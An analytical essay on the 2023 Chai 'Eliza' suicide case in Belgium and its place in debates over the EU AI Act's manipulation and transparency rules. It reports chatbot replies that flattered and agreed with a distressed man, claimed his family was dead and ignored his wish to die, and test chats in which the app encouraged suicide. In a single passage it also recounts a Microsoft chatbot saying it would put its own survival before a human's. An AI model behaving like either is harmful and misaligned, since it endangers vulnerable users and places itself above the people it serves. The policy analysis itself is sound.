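# The Chai Eliza case in the debate over chatbots in the EU AI Act

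## The death in Belgium and the draft law as it stood in March 2023

The Chai Eliza case concerns a Belgian man in his thirties who died by suicide in early 2023, after six weeks of conversation with Eliza, a chatbot persona on the app Chai. It became public on 28 March 2023, when the French-language Belgian daily La Libre published *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023), an interview with his widow. The European Union was then writing the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, called the death a serious precedent, and academics and consumer groups soon cited it as evidence that the draft dealt poorly with chatbots. Judging that criticism requires knowing what the draft contained and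 what happened in the case, since the first headlines got some of the facts wrong.

### The report of 28 March 2023

The newspaper used the pseudonyms Pierre and Claire for the couple. Pierre was a health researcher with two young children. He had started a doctorate but put it aside when his results disappointed him. About two years before the interview, he became anxious about climate change. He read about it obsessively, withdrew from his family and turned to religion. He also came to believe that people would not solve the problem and that only technology, especially artificial intelligence, still could. This belief probably matters for what followed, because it led him to give a chatbot more authority than most users would.

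Pierre began talking to Eliza six weeks before his death. He told Claire that it was a chatbot from an American start-up, and at first she paid little attention. After his death, she and her relatives found the conversations on his computer and phone. According to La Libre, which had access to them, Eliza's replies went along with nearly everything Pierre wrote and never contradicted him. Some expressed attachment and jealousy, and one said that his wife and children were dead. He raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza would take care of the planet. In the last exchange, the replies referred to his wish to die but did not encourage him to seek help. Claire told the newspaper that without Eliza he would still be alive, and a psychiatrist Pierre had occasionally consulted shared her view.

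### GPT-J, Chai and Eliza

Several early reports misidentified the technology behind Eliza. The introduction to the La Libre interview said Eliza used ChatGPT technology, and The Brussels Times first attributed the technology to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, then corrected the statement on 29 March. Eliza actually ran on a descendant of GPT-J, a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce plausible continuations) that the group EleutherAI had released openly for anyone to use and alter.

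Chai Research, a company in Palo Alto, California, with a handful of employees, altered GPT-J before using it in the app. Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023) gives the fullest account of how. The company fine-tuned the model over several rounds, which means it trained the finished model further on data it had chosen. It also used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's replies to train it to favour certain kinds of reply. Thomas Rialan, a co-founder, told Vice that it would be inaccurate to blame EleutherAI's model for the death, because all the work of making it "more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own. By his account, the features that people objected to in Eliza came from the firm that sold the app, which is also the firm on which the draft law would have placed its duties.

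The app offered personas on top of the model. Eliza was the default, and others had names like "possessive girlfriend". Users could make their own by writing an opening message, a few facts for the bot to remember and a prompt to shape the conversation. A search for Eliza also returned several user-made bots with that name and different personalities, so it is unclear from the name alone which version Pierre was using.

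Chai's app was a companion chatbot service, one that offers a friend, partner or confidant rather than a tool for a task. The company did not market it for mental health. De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023) quotes the slogan "Chat with AI friends" and reports that users got 70 free messages a day and persistent offers of a subscription at 14 euros a month. William Beauchamp, the other co-founder, said the app had five million users.

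Tests by De Standaard and Vice give some idea of how the app treated users in distress. A De Standaard reporter created a chatbot persona and, posing as a depressed person, talked to it about negative feelings. The bot tried a few times to cheer the reporter up, then encouraged suicide. The app never displayed a warning or referred the reporter to a helpline. Rialan replied that the bots were "meant to be friends", and a few days later sent a screenshot of a new warning that pointed users to an aid organisation. When Vice tested the app after that change, it still gave out dangerous information on explicit request. These tests show that the failure in Pierre's conversations was not isolated and that the company could add at least a rudimentary safeguard within days of a complaint, but they are not evidence of how Eliza's replies affected him.

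### Whether the chatbot caused the death

Very few people have read all six weeks of conversations, and only a small part has been published. Journalists at two other Belgian newsrooms had known about the case for weeks before the interview appeared. One newsroom asked through an intermediary whether the man had had psychological problems before he found Eliza, whether he might have been psychotic, and whether he was taking medication that affects behaviour. The intermediary dismissed the questions as intrusive, and the newsroom did not take part in the interview with the widow. Its journalists later said they had never been able to analyse the link between the chatbot and the suicide objectively.

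The interview partly answers one of those questions. About a year earlier, well before Pierre had heard of Eliza, Claire had urged him to go to a hospital emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him or to prescribe treatment. De Standaard also reports a history of psychological difficulties. This earlier vulnerability may have contributed to his death independently of any software, but Pierre had also come through one bad period without a chatbot and died during the next, when he was using one. Claire saw both periods, so her judgement about what would have happened without the chatbot deserves weight, although the logs cannot confirm it.

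Mieke De Ketelaere, an engineer who teaches the ethics and law of AI at Vlerick Business School, had a more dramatic theory. She had put the family in touch with the newspaper, and Lovens (2023) interviewed her for La Libre on the day the story appeared, in *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*. She had read exchanges between Pierre and the chatbot and thought that developers were behind the persona, feeding in scraps of human dialogue and amusing themselves at Pierre's expense. She based this on the style of the replies, which included exclamation marks and complaints about work, and on online discussions among people who built bots for the platform. But a model tuned to be emotional and engaging would produce that style without human intervention, and Chai openly said that it had tuned its model in this way, so this simpler explanation seems better.

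The most careful answer at the time came from Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and a prominent critic of large language models, who wrote a list of questions and answers on the case. Can anyone fully establish causation? No, he replied, since such events generally have several causes, near and remote. Nor was the chatbot wholly responsible, as the man "was clearly already vulnerable". Yet he saw some reason to think that it had contributed, and he pointed to the widow's remarks and to the final exchange, which he thought no competent professional would have conducted in that way. (He writes of a period of months, where the newspaper has six weeks.)

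That answer looks right on the published evidence, though the final exchange supports it less than Marcus suggests. The chatbot's incompetent reply shows that it failed to help a man in danger, but not that it made him worse. The better evidence for that is the newspaper's account of replies that endorsed the frightened man's reasoning for weeks while he cut himself off from everyone else. This account rests on one newspaper's reading of the logs.

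The published accounts of the case mention no inquest, no prosecution and no lawsuit by the family. In August 2023 the Safe AI Companion Collective, a group to which De Ketelaere belonged, filed complaints against Chai Research with Belgium's data protection authority and its economy ministry over age checks, transparency and the handling of personal data. In July 2024 Belgian authorities opened an investigation into the company after a complaint from the lawyer Pierre Dewitte.

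### The draft AI Act

In March 2023 the draft law had two official versions: the Commission's proposal of April 2021 and the amended text that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had adopted in December 2022. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, and the closed negotiations between the institutions, known as the trilogue, could not begin until it did.

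Both versions sort AI by risk. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal distinguishes between unacceptable-risk uses, which the law would ban, high-risk uses, which it would allow under conditions, and low- or minimal-risk uses. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, count four levels, because some systems below the high-risk level must still meet transparency requirements, while the rest have no new duties. De Ketelaere told Lovens that the draft put chatbots in the "acceptable risk" category. No category has that name, but she evidently meant the level at which transparency is the only requirement.

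The proposal covers any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name. For Eliza, that would have been Chai Research.

Article 5 of the proposal contains two bans on manipulation that might seem to fit the case. The first covers AI that deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", and the second covers AI that exploits the vulnerabilities of a specific group "due to their age, physical or mental disability". Both bans apply only when the aim is to materially distort someone's behaviour and the result is, or is likely to be, physical or psychological harm.

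The first, on subliminal techniques, fits the case badly. Pierre read every message, so any influence the flattery and declarations of attachment had on him came through text he could see. One could stretch "subliminal" to cover any influence whose workings the person fails to notice, but the Commission's own example does not encourage this. That example, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius report with some derision, is an inaudible sound in lorry cabs that pushes drivers to stay at the wheel longer than is safe.

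The second prohibition comes closer to covering the case, since severe anxiety might, read generously, count as a mental disability. But Chai offered its app to everybody, and a regulator would have had to show that the system exploited that group's weakness in order to distort its members' behaviour. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had highlighted this intent requirement two years earlier, observing that few vendors would admit to such an aim. They also objected to the harm condition, because harm can build up gradually without any single event crossing a threshold. The harm condition is perhaps the lesser obstacle in a case like Pierre's, since the words "likely to cause" would have let an authority rely on tests like those De Standaard ran, without establishing what caused his death.

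The European Commission deliberately kept the bans narrow, writing that existing data protection, consumer protection and digital services law could deal with other manipulative practices affecting adults. Critics were unpersuaded even before the Eliza story broke. In February 2023, a month earlier, Cohen (2023) concluded that the proposed bans were not tailored to what manipulative AI systems can do.

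The draft law classed an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first was when the system was a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needed a third-party safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. The second was when its use was listed in Annex III, which covered eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and migration, but not companionship. The Commission could later add uses only within those eight areas, so it could not have added companion chatbots this way.

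Under either route, a system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which the proposal takes from the provider's own instructions, advertising and technical documents. A chatbot sold as therapy might therefore have counted as a medical device, while much the same chatbot sold as a friend would not. Providers of high-risk systems would have had to manage foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, test it before release, arrange for human oversight and report serious incidents to the authorities. Chai would have had none of these duties, including the duty to report a user's death.

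The Council's version added rules for general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can serve many different purposes. That description fits GPT-J far better than anything in the 2021 proposal does. Under the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), certain high-risk requirements would also apply to such systems, though not directly. A later implementing act would specify how, after a consultation and an impact assessment. According to the Council's press release on its position, *Council of EU* (2022), the rules were meant for cases in which somebody builds general-purpose technology into a high-risk system. Since Eliza was not high-risk, the new provisions would not have covered it.

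The Council also broadened two of the prohibitions in Article 5. It extended the second to people who are vulnerable because of their social or economic situation, which does not describe Pierre, a graduate who lived comfortably. It extended the first to techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour, even if that is not their aim. That would have removed the problem of intent, but the technique still had to be subliminal.

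Article 52 of the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) requires providers to design AI systems "intended to interact with natural persons" so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. The Commission justified the duty by the specific risks of manipulation that these systems pose, and reasoned that people who know what they are dealing with can make an informed choice or step back.

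Eliza most plausibly fell only under the draft's transparency rule, which would have required Chai to make clear that Eliza was an AI before offering it to the public. Pierre knew that it was, and had told his wife so. National authorities would have had one further power, under Articles 65 and 67, to order changes to an AI system that endangered people's health or safety, or to take it off the market, even if it complied with every rule in the Act. But they could have used that power only after finding a danger.

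## How the case was cited in spring 2023

### Michel, De Ketelaere and the risk levels

Mathieu Michel met Pierre's family about a week before La Libre published its interview with the widow, and he issued a statement on the day it appeared. His first concern was that the use of technology must not "allow content publishers to escape their own responsibility", according to the statement quoted in La Libre's *A serious precedent that must be taken very seriously* (2023). The Brussels Times' *Belgian man commits suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* reports that he also wanted people to understand how algorithms affect what they come across online, including deepfakes (convincing fabricated images, audio and video), and wanted to protect them from AI applications that "pose a significant risk". To that end, he wanted the AI Act to place some applications at a higher level of risk, and he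 had set up a working group to study the draft and propose changes.

The published accounts of Michel's statement do not name the applications he had in mind. Classifying a companion chatbot as high-risk would have taken an amendment to the draft, since the Commission could not have added it to the high-risk list later. His phrase "content publishers" also fits the draft poorly, because the draft regulated how providers build and sell a system. Even if Eliza had been classified as high-risk, the draft would not have made Chai answerable for each reply as a publisher is for an article.

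Mieke De Ketelaere, the engineer who had put the family in touch with the newspaper, told Lovens the same day that chatbots belonged in the "unacceptable" or "high risk" category. She compared them with medicines, whose makers must test for side effects before selling them. She thought the chatbot should have ended the conversation or warned Pierre as soon as the word "suicide" came up.

But the two categories she named lead to very different laws. The draft banned unacceptable uses outright, yet De Ketelaere said in the same interview that ChatGPT and the new chatbots could be very interesting tools for certain tasks. Her comparison with medicines supports only the high-risk category, in which a provider tests a product before selling it. Even that category would have covered the assistant on a railway company's website if it had applied to chatbots in general. She described the danger of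 a bot that poses as a confidant, and a rule for companion chatbots alone would have matched that danger better.

*S'approprier l'intelligence artificielle et l'encadrer* (Lovens, 2023), an editorial the newspaper also ran on the day of the interview, argued that society should not leave AI to engineers, developers and entrepreneurs, and called for guard-rails where they are needed. Most of the editorial is about ChatGPT, and Michel's statement also dwelt on ChatGPT's popularity, although ChatGPT had no part in the death. The association with ChatGPT probably helped the case get attention but also drew some of that attention away from a small company's decision to tune a model for emotional engagement.

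At least one journalist thought that the campaign was claiming more than the evidence supported. Tim Verheyden covers technology and society for the Flemish public broadcaster VRT, one of the newsrooms that had known of the case for weeks. In *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit suicide?*, Verheyden (2023) recounts that when he asked the family's intermediary about the man's health, he was told that the goal mattered rather than the individual case. The goal was a discussion of how to prevent a repetition, including how the law could give such a chatbot a higher risk rating. Verheyden considered these good questions, but he thought that people were pushing very hard a story that was "just a little too simple".

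His complaint is fair, and it affects some of the demands more than others. Pierre's medical history matters to any claim that testing the chatbot on distressed users before release would have saved him, but not to whether companies should test companion chatbots this way.

### The open letter on manipulative AI

La Libre printed the French version of an open letter on 30 March, and the university KU Leuven put the letter online the next day under the title *We are not ready for manipulative AI – urgent need for action*. Its five authors were the legal scholars Nathalie Smuha, Pierre Dewitte and Yves Poullet, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, and De Ketelaere. Fifty academics co-signed, among them lawyers, engineers, doctors, philosophers and criminologists. (A better-known open letter of the same month asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause. The two have little in common beyond the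 date.)

Smuha, De Ketelaere, Coeckelbergh and colleagues (2023) took the death to show a risk of emotional manipulation. They argued that users react emotionally to a realistic conversation even when they know that a program is producing it. If so, a notice that says "this is an AI" only gives such users information they already have. Pierre, for example, had told his wife what Eliza was.

They wrote that the draft AI Act did not include chatbots as such on its high-risk list, so providers would only have to tell people that they were dealing with a bot. It prohibited manipulation only where it led to physical or mental harm, which they considered hard to prove. They expected the law to enter into force in 2025 at the earliest, which they called "too little, too late".

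The letter was right about the high-risk list and the notice, but it overestimated the draft's protection against manipulation. The draft's two bans on manipulation were so narrow that a chatbot like Eliza might not have fallen under either, and an authority would have had to settle that question before considering harm. The harm requirement itself was a little more workable than the letter suggests, because harm only had to be likely.

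The signatories hoped that member states and members of the European Parliament would strengthen the text with preventive controls and solid guarantees, but they did not propose wording. In the meantime, they called for a public awareness campaign and research into AI's effects on fundamental rights, and they asked developers to identify and deal with risks before giving the public access. They wrote that the least one could expect of designers was to make a tool available only once safeguards against its harmful effects existed. They also anticipated the complaint that regulation slows innovation, arguing that a solid law would encourage innovation that respects democratic values.

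Dewitte, a researcher at KU Leuven, went further in comments to the newspaper Le Soir, which Vice reported in English. He said the case showed "an extremely strong emotional dependence", strong enough to lead a father to suicide, and that the conversation history showed how few safeguards the chatbot had. The second claim is better supported, because readers can see that nothing interrupted the last exchange. The claim that dependence on Eliza led to the death is an inference, and the man's troubles had begun well before he opened the app.

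### What Chai did

Chai's founders did not dispute that something had gone wrong or blame EleutherAI's model for it. One of them told La Libre that the team was "working to improve the safety of the AI", according to Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven* (2023). William Beauchamp told Vice that the company had "worked around the clock" on its new crisis message from the moment it heard of the death. He compared the message to the help text that Twitter and Instagram display under worrying posts.

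The company sent Vice a screenshot in which a bot named Emiko answers a general question about suicide with a helpline. Vice's later test suggests that the warning worked on the sort of question a developer would think of first but failed on an explicit request, where it mattered more. Before the company added the warning, De Standaard had noted that Chai filtered sexual content, though users could switch the filter off. The company therefore had some means of screening conversations but had not applied it to self-harm.

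Even a warning that always worked would have met only part of the criticism. It would have given Pierre a telephone number in the final exchange, as De Ketelaere had asked, and that might have helped. But it would not have changed the preceding weeks, when Eliza's replies endorsed his fears and presented the chatbot as a rival to his wife for his affection. Those replies did not necessarily contain any word that would trigger a filter. Beauchamp's description of the product does not suggest that Chai saw such conversations as a fault. He told Vice that the company wanted to maximise what users get from "this model that they can love" and that some users had asked to marry it.

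### The comparison with novels

Gary Marcus, who urged his readers to sign the academics' letter, published questions and answers on the case in early April. He asked why a chatbot matters when people have also killed themselves after reading books. He answered that every life matters, that chatbots operate on a very large scale, and that people develop an intimacy with them.

One of his readers agreed that chatbots need guard-rails and that the existing ones were feeble, but asked what made chatbots a new kind of menace. Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774) allegedly set off a wave of suicides, and the reader asked what wrong Eliza had done that Goethe had not. Audiences also cannot help responding to Batman or King Lear. If AI is manipulative because people respond to it involuntarily, the reader argued, then so is most literature.

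The objection succeeds against the argument as the reader put it, because involuntary emotion cannot be the whole difference. But the conversations that La Libre described differ from any novel in another way. *Werther* has the same words for everyone, while Eliza's replies responded to what Pierre had just typed, so they could build on his particular fear and do so again the next morning. One reply stated that his real wife and children were dead.

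Another difference is that Goethe's publisher could read the book before selling it, whereas Chai could not read Eliza's replies before Pierre did. The provider of a chatbot can only test how the system tends to respond. This difference probably matters most for a law, and it supports the demand for testing before release better than the appeal to emotion does.

A commenter on an English translation of De Standaard's report imagined the dialogue between Pierre and Eliza taking place between two real people, then on a stage, then in a video game whose player selects the lines. The commenter found only the first horrific, but thought that users seem to experience a chatbot as a real person, even though its makers are in effect giving an actor a role. The commenter proposed showing users a scene with two characters and letting them control one, so that they might learn to treat the chatbot as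 fiction.

Some philosophers hold that people who talk to chatbots are engaging in make-believe, much as they do with interactive fiction. In *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, Friend and Goffin (2025) find insight in this view but argue that it does not resolve the ethical concerns, which include dependency and delusion. Pierre's case gives their argument some support, because a man who offers to sacrifice himself if an AI will look after the planet is no longer pretending, even if he was at first.

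### BEUC and the law already in force

On 12 April BEUC, the Brussels-based federation of European consumer organisations, wrote about the case to the Consumer Safety Network, through which the Commission brings national product safety authorities together. BEUC argued that these authorities should investigate now, mainly because the AI Act would not apply for another three or four years. It added that the Act would then deal mostly with high-risk systems and that its treatment of chatbots like this one was unclear.

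"Unclear" fairly describes the Council's unfinished rules for general-purpose AI. It fits the app itself less well, because both official versions of the Act imposed little more than the transparency duty on it.

BEUC also criticized that disclosure duty, using Replika, a competitor of Chai, as its example. Replika is a better example than Pierre, because a critic could dismiss one severely anxious man as an exception. Replika advertised itself as "the AI companion who cares", so its customers knew it was an AI, and many still became attached to it. Vice reported that when the company restricted erotic role-play in early 2023, some users who had come to depend on the bot suffered mental health crises. This is good evidence that disclosure does not prevent attachment, and UWM's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes later research that supports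 the same conclusion. It is weaker evidence of manipulation, because the users were distressed by the company removing a feature, not by anything the bot wrote.

BEUC sent a second letter to the network of consumer protection authorities, which deals with unfair and misleading commercial practices. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported on both letters on 24 April. In the second, Ursula Pachl, BEUC's deputy director general, asked the authorities to investigate the risks "as a matter of urgency", find out where such systems were on the market and consider remedies. BEUC's concern here went beyond companionship. It worried that chatbots produce text that looks reliable but is often wrong, which can mislead consumers, and that children are more exposed to this than adults. In a later press release, *Consumer groups call on regulators to investigate generative AI risks*, BEUC also asked legislators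 to make the Act "as watertight as possible" and to require safe, fair and transparent output from every generative AI system.

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority used existing law to act against Replika, partly because the app had no proper age checks. In *The risks of AI companion chatbots*, Dewitte doubted that this had changed much. He called the new age checks window dressing and noted that erotic role-play had returned as a paid feature. He argued that regulators were settling for piecemeal fixes when they could have used data protection and product safety law to demand a proper assessment of the risks.

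Dewitte and his colleagues in the Safe AI Companion Collective (SAICC) tried to obtain such an assessment from Belgian authorities. SAICC's *Complaint regarding chatbots offered by Chai Research Corp* (2023), their consumer complaint, gives 3 June as its filing date, though the complaints became known under an August date. It relies on the general safety duty in Belgian economic law, which covers both products and services and so avoids a dispute over whether an app is a product. The collective argued that Chai sold "friendship" to anyone with a phone, including minors and emotionally unstable people, without adequate warning of what the bots might write and apparently without first assessing the risks. The collective asked the economy ministry to investigate and to consider measures against the product.

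One weakness of the complaint, which the collective more or less admits, is that no safety standard for AI chatbots existed in Belgium or internationally. The collective instead measured Chai against the Commission's 2004 guidelines on dangerous consumer products and its non-binding 2019 ethics guidelines for AI. The collective also wrote that Chai did not sufficiently emphasise that a computer controlled the bots, which is doubtful because the company's slogan was "Chat with AI friends".

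### Michel's answer in June

Michel returned to the case on 7 June, before the justice committee of the Belgian Chamber. Erik Gilissen of the Flemish nationalist party Vlaams Belang had asked about ChatGPT and privacy, and Michel brought up Eliza himself. According to the record (Belgian Chamber of Representatives, *Commission de la Justice*, 2023), he said that the family's story had touched him deeply and showed the dark side of uncontrolled AI, so he fully understood the call for a six-month moratorium on the riskiest forms of AI.

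The inference does not hold, because the moratorium proposed in the pause letter would not have affected Eliza. It covered the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Eliza ran on a descendant of GPT-J, a far smaller model that anyone could already download.

His other proposals were more relevant. He said the Council's position on the AI Act was six months old and dated from a time when there was no ChatGPT. (OpenAI had in fact released ChatGPT a few days before the ministers adopted their text, too late to affect it.) He wanted to reopen discussion of the risk levels for certain forms of AI in the coming trilogue. Belgium was already arguing for this, and would make it a priority when it took over the presidency of the Council in early 2024. A week earlier he had also proposed to his European colleagues an EU agency for algorithms, which would check that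 applications work properly and that users get full information about them. He did not mention the working group he had announced in March, and he again did not say which forms of AI should move to a higher risk level.

Gilissen did not address Eliza in his reply. He was talking about ChatGPT's fabrications, and observed that libraries are full of invented stories and that readers share responsibility for working out whether a text is fiction. That rule is defensible for fabrications, but it would have been little use to Pierre, who knew he was talking to a machine and trusted it partly for that reason.

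## What the negotiators changed, June 2023 to 2024

On 14 June 2023, a week after Michel spoke to the Belgian committee, the European Parliament adopted its amendments to the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary of the text, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). The trilogue opened the same day and produced a deal in December. Between the 2021 draft and the final law, legislators rewrote the manipulation ban and added rules for the models that chatbots run on. They made only small changes to the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, and they did not put companion chatbots on the high-risk list.

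### The manipulation ban

The Commission's draft covered only "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness". Parliament kept those words and added "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", which can include a message that the user reads in full. The final Act kept this addition. Some of the legislators' other changes to the ban make it harder to apply.

| | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
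|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Subliminal | Subliminal, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" | As in Parliament's text |
| Link to behaviour | "In order to" distort it | Objective or effect of distorting it | "Objective, or the effect" of distorting it |
| Vulnerabilities | A group's age or disability | A person's or group's age, abilities, personality traits, or social or economic situation | A person's or group's age, disability, or social or economic situation |
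| Harm | Physical or psychological | Significant | Significant |

The Council began the move from intention to effect in its own text of December 2022, more than three months before La Libre's story. Parliament's summary mentions only an aim when describing manipulative techniques, but the article that members adopted also covers effects. A regulator no longer has to show that a company wanted to distort anyone's behaviour, but because of the word "purposefully", the company can still argue that nobody meant its system to use manipulative techniques.

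In the trilogue, the negotiators removed Parliament's protection for people whose "known or predicted personality traits" a system might exploit. This protection could have covered someone who was unusually suggestible but neither ill nor poor. Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, supported the idea but objected that nobody had defined personality traits. They wanted the law to protect a person's full "psychometric profile", meaning all the psychological characteristics that a system can measure or infer. A closely related article, *Vague concepts in the EU AI Act will not protect citizens*, also proposed definitions of manipulation, deception and an informed decision. The final Act's list of definitions does not include manipulation or deception.

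The negotiators kept Parliament's reference to an individual person. Cohen had criticised the draft for treating vulnerability as a trait of groups, even though AI systems can find and exploit weaknesses in one person's decision-making. The final wording partly meets this criticism. A regulator can now start from one person's situation, but still has to trace the weakness to age, disability or social or economic circumstances.

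The change in the harm condition is harder to judge. "Significant harm" can include financial loss, which "physical or psychological harm" did not, but it also sets a higher threshold. Under the ban on manipulative techniques, the system must also "appreciably" impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Proving this means establishing what the person would have done without the AI, which nobody has been able to do in Pierre's case. The academics had complained in their open letter that harm was difficult to prove, and the final ban seems to require more proof than the draft they criticised.

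### The transparency duty

Parliament wanted the notice that people are dealing with an AI to be "timely, clear and intelligible". Where relevant, the notice would also cover which functions used AI, whether a human oversaw the system and who was responsible for its decisions.

The final Article 50 requires less information. People must be clearly told that they are dealing with an AI system no later than their first interaction with it. A provider can omit the notice if this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", a test already in the Council's 2022 text. These rules do not address the objection, made in the open letter and by BEUC, that people become attached to chatbots they know to be machines.

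Negotiators did extend the transparency rules to cover the marking of AI-generated content. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat and one of the two rapporteurs who led Parliament's work on the Act, told members in June 2023 that the trilogue would have to spell out the rules on watermarking such content. The final Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. This may help people recognise a fake photograph, but it does little for someone who opens an app knowing he will talk to an AI.

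In April 2024, a few weeks before the Act's adoption, the Flemish socialist Kris Verduyckt asked Michel in a committee of the Belgian Chamber about telephone calls that use AI-generated voices to mislead voters. According to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Compte rendu analytique* (2024), Michel answered that the Act did not ban systems that can produce deepfakes but required their users to disclose them. He did not mention Eliza, though he had little reason to in answering that question.

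### The rules for the underlying models

Parliament also wrote duties for providers of "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and which other companies can adapt to many tasks. These providers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whatever the size of the model. Providers of generative systems such as ChatGPT would also have had to disclose that the output came from an AI, include safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

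The final Act replaces the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and divides the duties by capability. All providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. They must also document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, although openly released models are largely exempt from this. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold that only the largest models of the time approached.

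For critics who wanted companies to deal with risks before releasing a chatbot, this was a step back from Parliament's version. Parliament's duty to reduce foreseeable risks to health would have applied to small models too, although it fell on the model's maker rather than on the company that turned the model into a companion. The final law replaced this general duty with rules about dangers on a much larger scale than the harm one chatbot might do to one user.

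Discussion of these rules began before the alarm about ChatGPT. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reported at the time that member states' officials were already discussing a French compromise text on general-purpose AI on 17 May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and ten months before the Belgian case became public. Parliament's drafters said ChatGPT made the subject much more urgent. Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal and the other rapporteur, told members that generative AI had taken him "by surprise and by storm".

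### The plenary debate of 13 June

Tudorache was speaking in the debate on the eve of Parliament's vote. The Belgian case does not appear in the full record, the European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023). Much of the debate concerned facial recognition, because the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) had tabled late amendments that would have let the police use it in real time to find missing children or prevent terrorism. Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on 'AI Act', EPP lobbying* described the same division over facial recognition and a broad consensus on generative AI.

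That consensus went against Michel and De Ketelaere's demand for a higher risk level. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, said her group had chosen quality standards for general-purpose and generative AI instead of bans or high-risk status, and she warned against fantasies of overregulation. Deirdre Clune, speaking for the EPP, called transparency "the absolute minimum". Both were talking about broad technologies such as ChatGPT, so their arguments did not exclude a narrower rule for chatbots sold as friends, but nobody in the debate proposed one.

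The speeches in the debate were short, so a single omission would mean little, but two contributions make the failure to mention the case more telling. In one, a written statement, Tom Vandenkendelaere, a Belgian member of the EPP, opposed classifying all generative AI as high-risk and preferred an intermediate category with extra transparency duties. He added that Parliament's text contained further safeguards for generative AI in risky applications that could damage people's health. He did not mention the death that Belgian newspapers had covered eleven weeks earlier, though this was an obvious place for a Belgian politician to cite it.

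The other came from Milan Uhrík, a Slovak member outside the political groups, who wanted to show how frightening AI could be. He told the story of a student who had asked a Microsoft chatbot whether it would put its own survival or a human's first, and the chatbot answered that it would choose its own. The Belgian case would have been a far stronger example if it had been widely known among members.

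Members paid very little attention to manipulation itself. Adam Bielan, a Polish conservative, praised the safeguards against "manipulative practices" in half a sentence. His colleague Elżbieta Kruk described the ban as one on manipulation through subliminal techniques, although the text before Parliament already went further. Widening the ban seems to have been a drafting matter for specialists, and few other members felt any need to defend it.

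Members also raised chatbots in written questions to the Commission. Beigneux (2023), in *Artificial intelligence*, asked about criminals' use of ChatGPT. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish social democrat, asked in *Very large online platforms and the use of AI systems* (2023) whether the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, covered Snapchat's chatbot My AI, which reportedly gave children harmful, potentially addictive content. Her question came closest to the concerns about Eliza, but it was about a different app and law.

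A question from Gianantonio Da Re, an Italian member of the far-right Identity and Democracy group, may indirectly reflect the case. Da Re (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and consumer protection*, drew on warnings from consumer associations in 13 member states and wrote that ChatGPT could deceive, manipulate and even harm users. BEUC, which represents such associations, had cited the Belgian death in April, but Da Re called ChatGPT the "most notorious example".

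### Where the wider ban came from

Proposals to extend the ban beyond subliminal techniques predate the case. The Future of Life Institute (2022), a non-profit, published a paper on manipulation and the AI Act in January 2022. *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act*, a paper from the same year by Matija Franklin, Hal Ashton, Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong, set out gaps in the draft ban and used behavioural science to widen the idea of a subliminal technique.

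The four returned to the subject on 21 March 2023, one week before La Libre published its interview. In *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, they argued that the law "must acknowledge non-subliminal techniques" that materially distort behaviour. They cited a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, which found that subliminal messages had a small and statistically insignificant effect on people. If that is right, the Commission had proposed to ban a technique that hardly works but not more effective ones.

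They were mainly concerned with recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what people see online. Such a system learns users' preferences from their behavior, but its recommendations also change those preferences, which then shape what it recommends next. Small influences can therefore add up to a large change that the user never chose. The description also fits fairly well a chatbot that agrees with a frightened man every day for six weeks.

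They too argued from a death, that of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl who died in 2017 after Instagram and Pinterest had shown her large amounts of material about depression and self-harm. They wrote that the coroner had held the algorithms responsible, but the coroner concluded only that online content had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". Still, the argument that software can do serious harm through content users are aware of seeing already had a documented case supporting it, with an official finding on causation that the Belgian case lacks.

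Parliament's text partly resembles their list of demands. It covered techniques that are not subliminal, and its reference to personality traits is close to their proposal to treat measurable psychological differences as vulnerabilities. It left out their proposal to count lost time and lost autonomy as harms. The resemblance shows that the main ideas were circulating before anyone outside a small circle had heard of Pierre, though it does not prove that members took the wording from that list.

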